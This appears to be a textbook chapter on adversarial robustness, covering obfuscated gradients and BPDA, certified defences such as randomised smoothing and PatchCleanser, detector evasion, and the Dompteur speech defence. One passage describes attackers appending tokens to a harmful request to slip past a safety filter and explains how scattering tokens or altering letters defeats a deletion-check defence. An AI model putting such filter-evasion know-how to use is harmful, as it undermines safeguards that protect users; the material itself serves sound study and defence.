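Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the classifier's errors. The researchers identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and found a way to get around each one.

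Some defences process the picture with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g includes a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. But g is supposed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore run g as normal and then pretend, when computing the gradient, that it did nothing:

∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. The general form of this trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

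Other defences change the picture or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this, as it did for patches that had to work in any position. The remaining defences pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The attacker avoids this chain by rewriting the search in terms of other variables.

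These methods reduced the accuracy of four of the seven defences that hid their gradients to 0%, and that of the other three to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and both remained at least as robust as claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence obscures its gradient. A one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. Random guessing may find errors that a gradient-based attack missed. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, the attack is faulty.

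Standard tests have made such mistakes less common. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that re-testing more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack showed published figures were often over ten points too high. But AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to an adversarially trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10% because an attack using BPDA found more errors. The network without the step scores 73.71%. RobustBench also lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%, while the network alone scores 42.66%. The step's apparent benefit on these two datasets seems to have come from weakening the attack, and MeanSparse's 62.1% on ImageNet may be too high for the same reason.

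### Three guarantees

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every attack of a certain form, including those nobody has thought of.

For small perturbations, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label's true share of the votes is p, and p is more than half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

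R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. The formula is the same one that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a classifier's nearest error. They assumed a flat decision boundary, which is the worst case for the vote, so here the formula gives a guaranteed minimum. The method can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty.

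A radius of 0.58 is small. Turning one black pixel white in a grey-scale picture exceeds it. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values, each value can change by about 2.7 steps out of 255, compared with 8 in the usual test. The guarantee is also only that the label will not change, so it can hold for a wrong label. If a classifier calls a piece of static a baseball in 99% of noisy copies, that label also gets a radius of 0.58.

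More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes pictures harder to classify. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that high noise still significantly reduced performance on every task and at every model size.

PatchCleanser uses masks to defend against patches. Suppose the attacker can add one patch of at most a known size. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they differ, the defender takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If a minority label stays the same under all of these second masks, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the majority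 label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that, before the attack, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 630 pairs. If a mask produces a wrong minority label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label, so the defence rejects the wrong one. If the patch has fooled the majority, the mask that covers it gives the correct label, and the defence accepts that label because it stays the same under every second mask. The proof fails if the patch is larger than expected or if there are two patches far apart. It also doesn't cover a faint pattern over the whole picture, because some of the pattern remains visible under every mask.

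Deletion checks do a similar job for text. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defender runs the filter on the full text, then with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20, and blocks the request if the filter flags any version. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the defender also blocks it with any ending of up to 20 tokens.

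This check assumes that the attacker adds tokens in a known place and leaves the rest alone. If the attacker could scatter 20 tokens through a text of 120, there would be about 3 × 10²² ways to delete 20 of them. If the attacker changed one letter of the request itself, none of the shortened versions would match the original. Checking more versions also raises the chance of blocking a harmless text by mistake. The check works for a filter only because one harmful version is enough to justify blocking. That rule doesn't carry over to a question-answering model, because deleting the end of a paragraph may remove the right answer along with the distractor.

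### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Static has no correct label, so the natural defence is to reject it. A detector gives each input a familiarity score s(x), based for example on how closely it resembles the training data, and the system rejects any input that scores below a threshold t. This can work well against an attacker who does not know about the detector.

An attacker who does know can add the detector to the search:

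minimise L(f(x), y) + c · max(0, t − s(x))

Here y is the label the attacker wants and c sets the detector's weight. The second term is zero once the detector accepts the input. The search now looks for noise that the classifier labels with confidence and the detector accepts. The detector stops the attack only if no such noise exists or the search cannot find it.

Several detectors have failed in this way. One of the nine papers that Athalye and colleagues tested proposed a detector for altered pictures, and their attack cut accuracy to 5%. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit networks to recognise fooling images, but the retrained networks gave confident labels to new ones. The detector for hidden voice commands missed many commands made by another method, even without such a search.

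*Dompteur* describes a similar case in speech, a detector that transcribes a recording twice, once as a whole and once in segments, and compares the results. The two transcripts should match for ordinary speech but differ for an altered recording. The detector worked against existing attacks, and its designers also tested it against several of their own, but later work found that the designers' attacks had been too weak. *Dompteur* also predicts that a detector trained to spot outliers will probably fail against attackers who know how it works.

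The best counterexample is a network that Hein and colleagues trained on noise optimised to fool it, after which it made only low-confidence predictions on such noise. This is adversarial training that starts from noise, and its protection is limited in much the same way as that of ordinary adversarial training, because the network still made high-confidence predictions on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

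Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is also poorly suited to concatenative examples. The sentence about Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" is ordinary English on the same topic as the paragraph, so a detector strict enough to reject it would probably reject many legitimate paragraphs too.

### Removing what people cannot hear

The 2021 *Dompteur* study accepted that attackers would always find some altered speech recordings that work, and tried instead to make sure that people could hear the change.

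The researchers added two filters to Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. One removes pitches below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which speech hardly needs. The other computes the hearing threshold for each moment and pitch, accounting for masking, and deletes any part of the sound that is less than Φ decibels above it, where Φ is a setting unrelated to the bell-curve function. At Φ = 0, the filter removes only what people cannot hear, and higher values also remove faint audible sound.

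The original recogniser had learned to use inaudible sound, so applying the hearing filter to its input raised its word error rate from 5.9% to 8.7%. A version retrained on filtered speech had an error rate of about 6% with or without the filter.

The researchers tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". The attacker knew everything about the system and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. An older attack that hides the perturbation below the hearing threshold failed every time, because the filter removed exactly what the attack had added. The researchers then adapted the attack to the filters. The table shows the best result for each recording over several attempts, with the older attack on the original recogniser for comparison. A negative number in the last column means the perturbation was louder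 than the speech.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, ordinary speech (%) | Successful attacks (of 50) | Speech minus perturbation (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Φ = 0 | 6.1 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Φ = 6 | 6.5 | 46 | −4.7 |
| Φ = 9 | 6.7 | 27 | −7.1 |
| Φ = 12 | 7.4 | 2 | −15.6 |
| Φ = 14 | 7.8 | 0 | none succeeded |

The study's headline result is that perturbations became 24 decibels louder on average. This figure compares the first row with Φ = 12, so it is based on two successful attacks. At Φ = 0, where every attack succeeded, the difference was about 5 decibels. The stricter settings work mainly by preventing attacks, but they also cause more errors on ordinary speech. Still, in a listening test with 355 people, listeners could easily tell the examples made against the filtered recogniser from both clean recordings and the examples made against the original recogniser.

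*Dompteur* therefore makes altered examples audible, but it should do little against hidden voice commands, which are already audible. The paper's longer-term goal is a recogniser so close to human hearing that an attacker would have to change a recording until listeners heard the target phrase themselves. Such a recogniser would help against both kinds.

### What carries over?

Defences carry over most clearly within the altered kind. Wang and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet model only against ℓ∞ perturbations, then tested it with two other distances, ℓ2 and ℓ1, the second of which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% for ℓ∞, 70.4% for an ℓ2 budget of 2, and 46.7% for an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier model trained in the same way scored 56.2% on the ℓ2 test and 33.8% on the ℓ1 test.

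Network design and picture size also affect this carry-over. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first stage of a network, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few layers of overlapping filters. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a network with this change had about the same ℓ∞ robustness as a similar one without it (56.3% against 55.8%) but higher ℓ2 robustness (49.4% against 44.7%). Testing a larger network of this type on bigger pictures raised its ℓ∞ robustness by less than 2 percentage points and its ℓ1 robustness by more than 11.

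The ℓ1 test is the closest of these to a sticker attack. Each pixel has three colour values, so a budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 25 black pixels white, and those pixels could form a 5 × 5 square. Training against faint patterns therefore seems to protect somewhat against very small, strong changes. But that square covers less than a thousandth of the picture, and the patches that reliably produce a chosen label are much larger.

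Adversarial training should also help somewhat with ordinary photographs that have random grain. By Ford and colleagues' formula, a classifier whose nearest error is at distance 0.5 can misclassify only about 3 in 10 million copies with noise of σ = 0.1. But nothing in the training lowers the model's confidence on static that contains no photograph, because most pixels in static differ from those in any training picture by far more than 8/255, so the training's inner search never reaches it.

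Adversarial training has no standard equivalent for distractors, because researchers have not agreed on a budget to search within. Retraining on distractors helped Yang and colleagues' models much more widely than it helped BiDAF. Variety in the training examples may explain the difference, but the two studies also used very different models.

### When a model ignores real changes

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore every change within the budget, which is harmless only if none of those changes alters the correct answer. In 2019 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues studied the reverse of an altered example, in which a change alters the correct answer but not the model's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. In one of them, changing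 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

The argument depends on ε*, the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different correct label. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes up to a chosen size. If that size is below ε*, larger changes that mean nothing to people may still fool the model. If it is above ε*, the model learns to ignore at least one change that alters the correct label. A distance measure that always ranked pictures as people do would remove the conflict. But anyone with such a measure could label any new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the measure is as hard as the classification task.

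To test this, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits. For each one, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people gave a different label to 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by the researcher.

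The designers of one network had proved that it would keep the right label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it matched people's labels for those digits only 63% of the time, and for the handmade ones only 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right under any change of up to 0.4, which is often false at 0.4.

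Undefended networks did better on this test than defended ones. With a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of the digits that people had relabelled, while a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method gave it to none. These percentages come from few pictures, because the program changed people's answers for only about a fifth of its digits at that budget. When the program instead changed about 26 pixels by any amount, the undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the relabelled digits, and a network designed to resist such changes agreed on 38%.

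A network can ignore real changes to a digit and still score well on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by regularities in the data that survive large perturbations but don't define the digit. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 does not remove it. Test digits contain the same regularity, so relying on it does no harm until somebody deliberately draws an unusual digit.

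These budgets are much larger than those used for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 40% of a pixel's range, compared with about 3% for the standard 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues still found some harm in digit networks trained with budgets below 0.1. They also cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, so defences that aim for 32/255 look misguided. There is less reason to worry about 8/255.

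The failure resembles the overstability that added sentences exploit, so training against small perturbations could in principle make a model easier to distract. The digit experiment does not test this, but it does show that the harm can be reduced. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the robust networks agreed with people more often, although those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one. They also cite a benefit of adversarial training. Ordinary networks can give almost the same raw scores to two pictures that people label differently, but such pairs are hard to find for robust networks.
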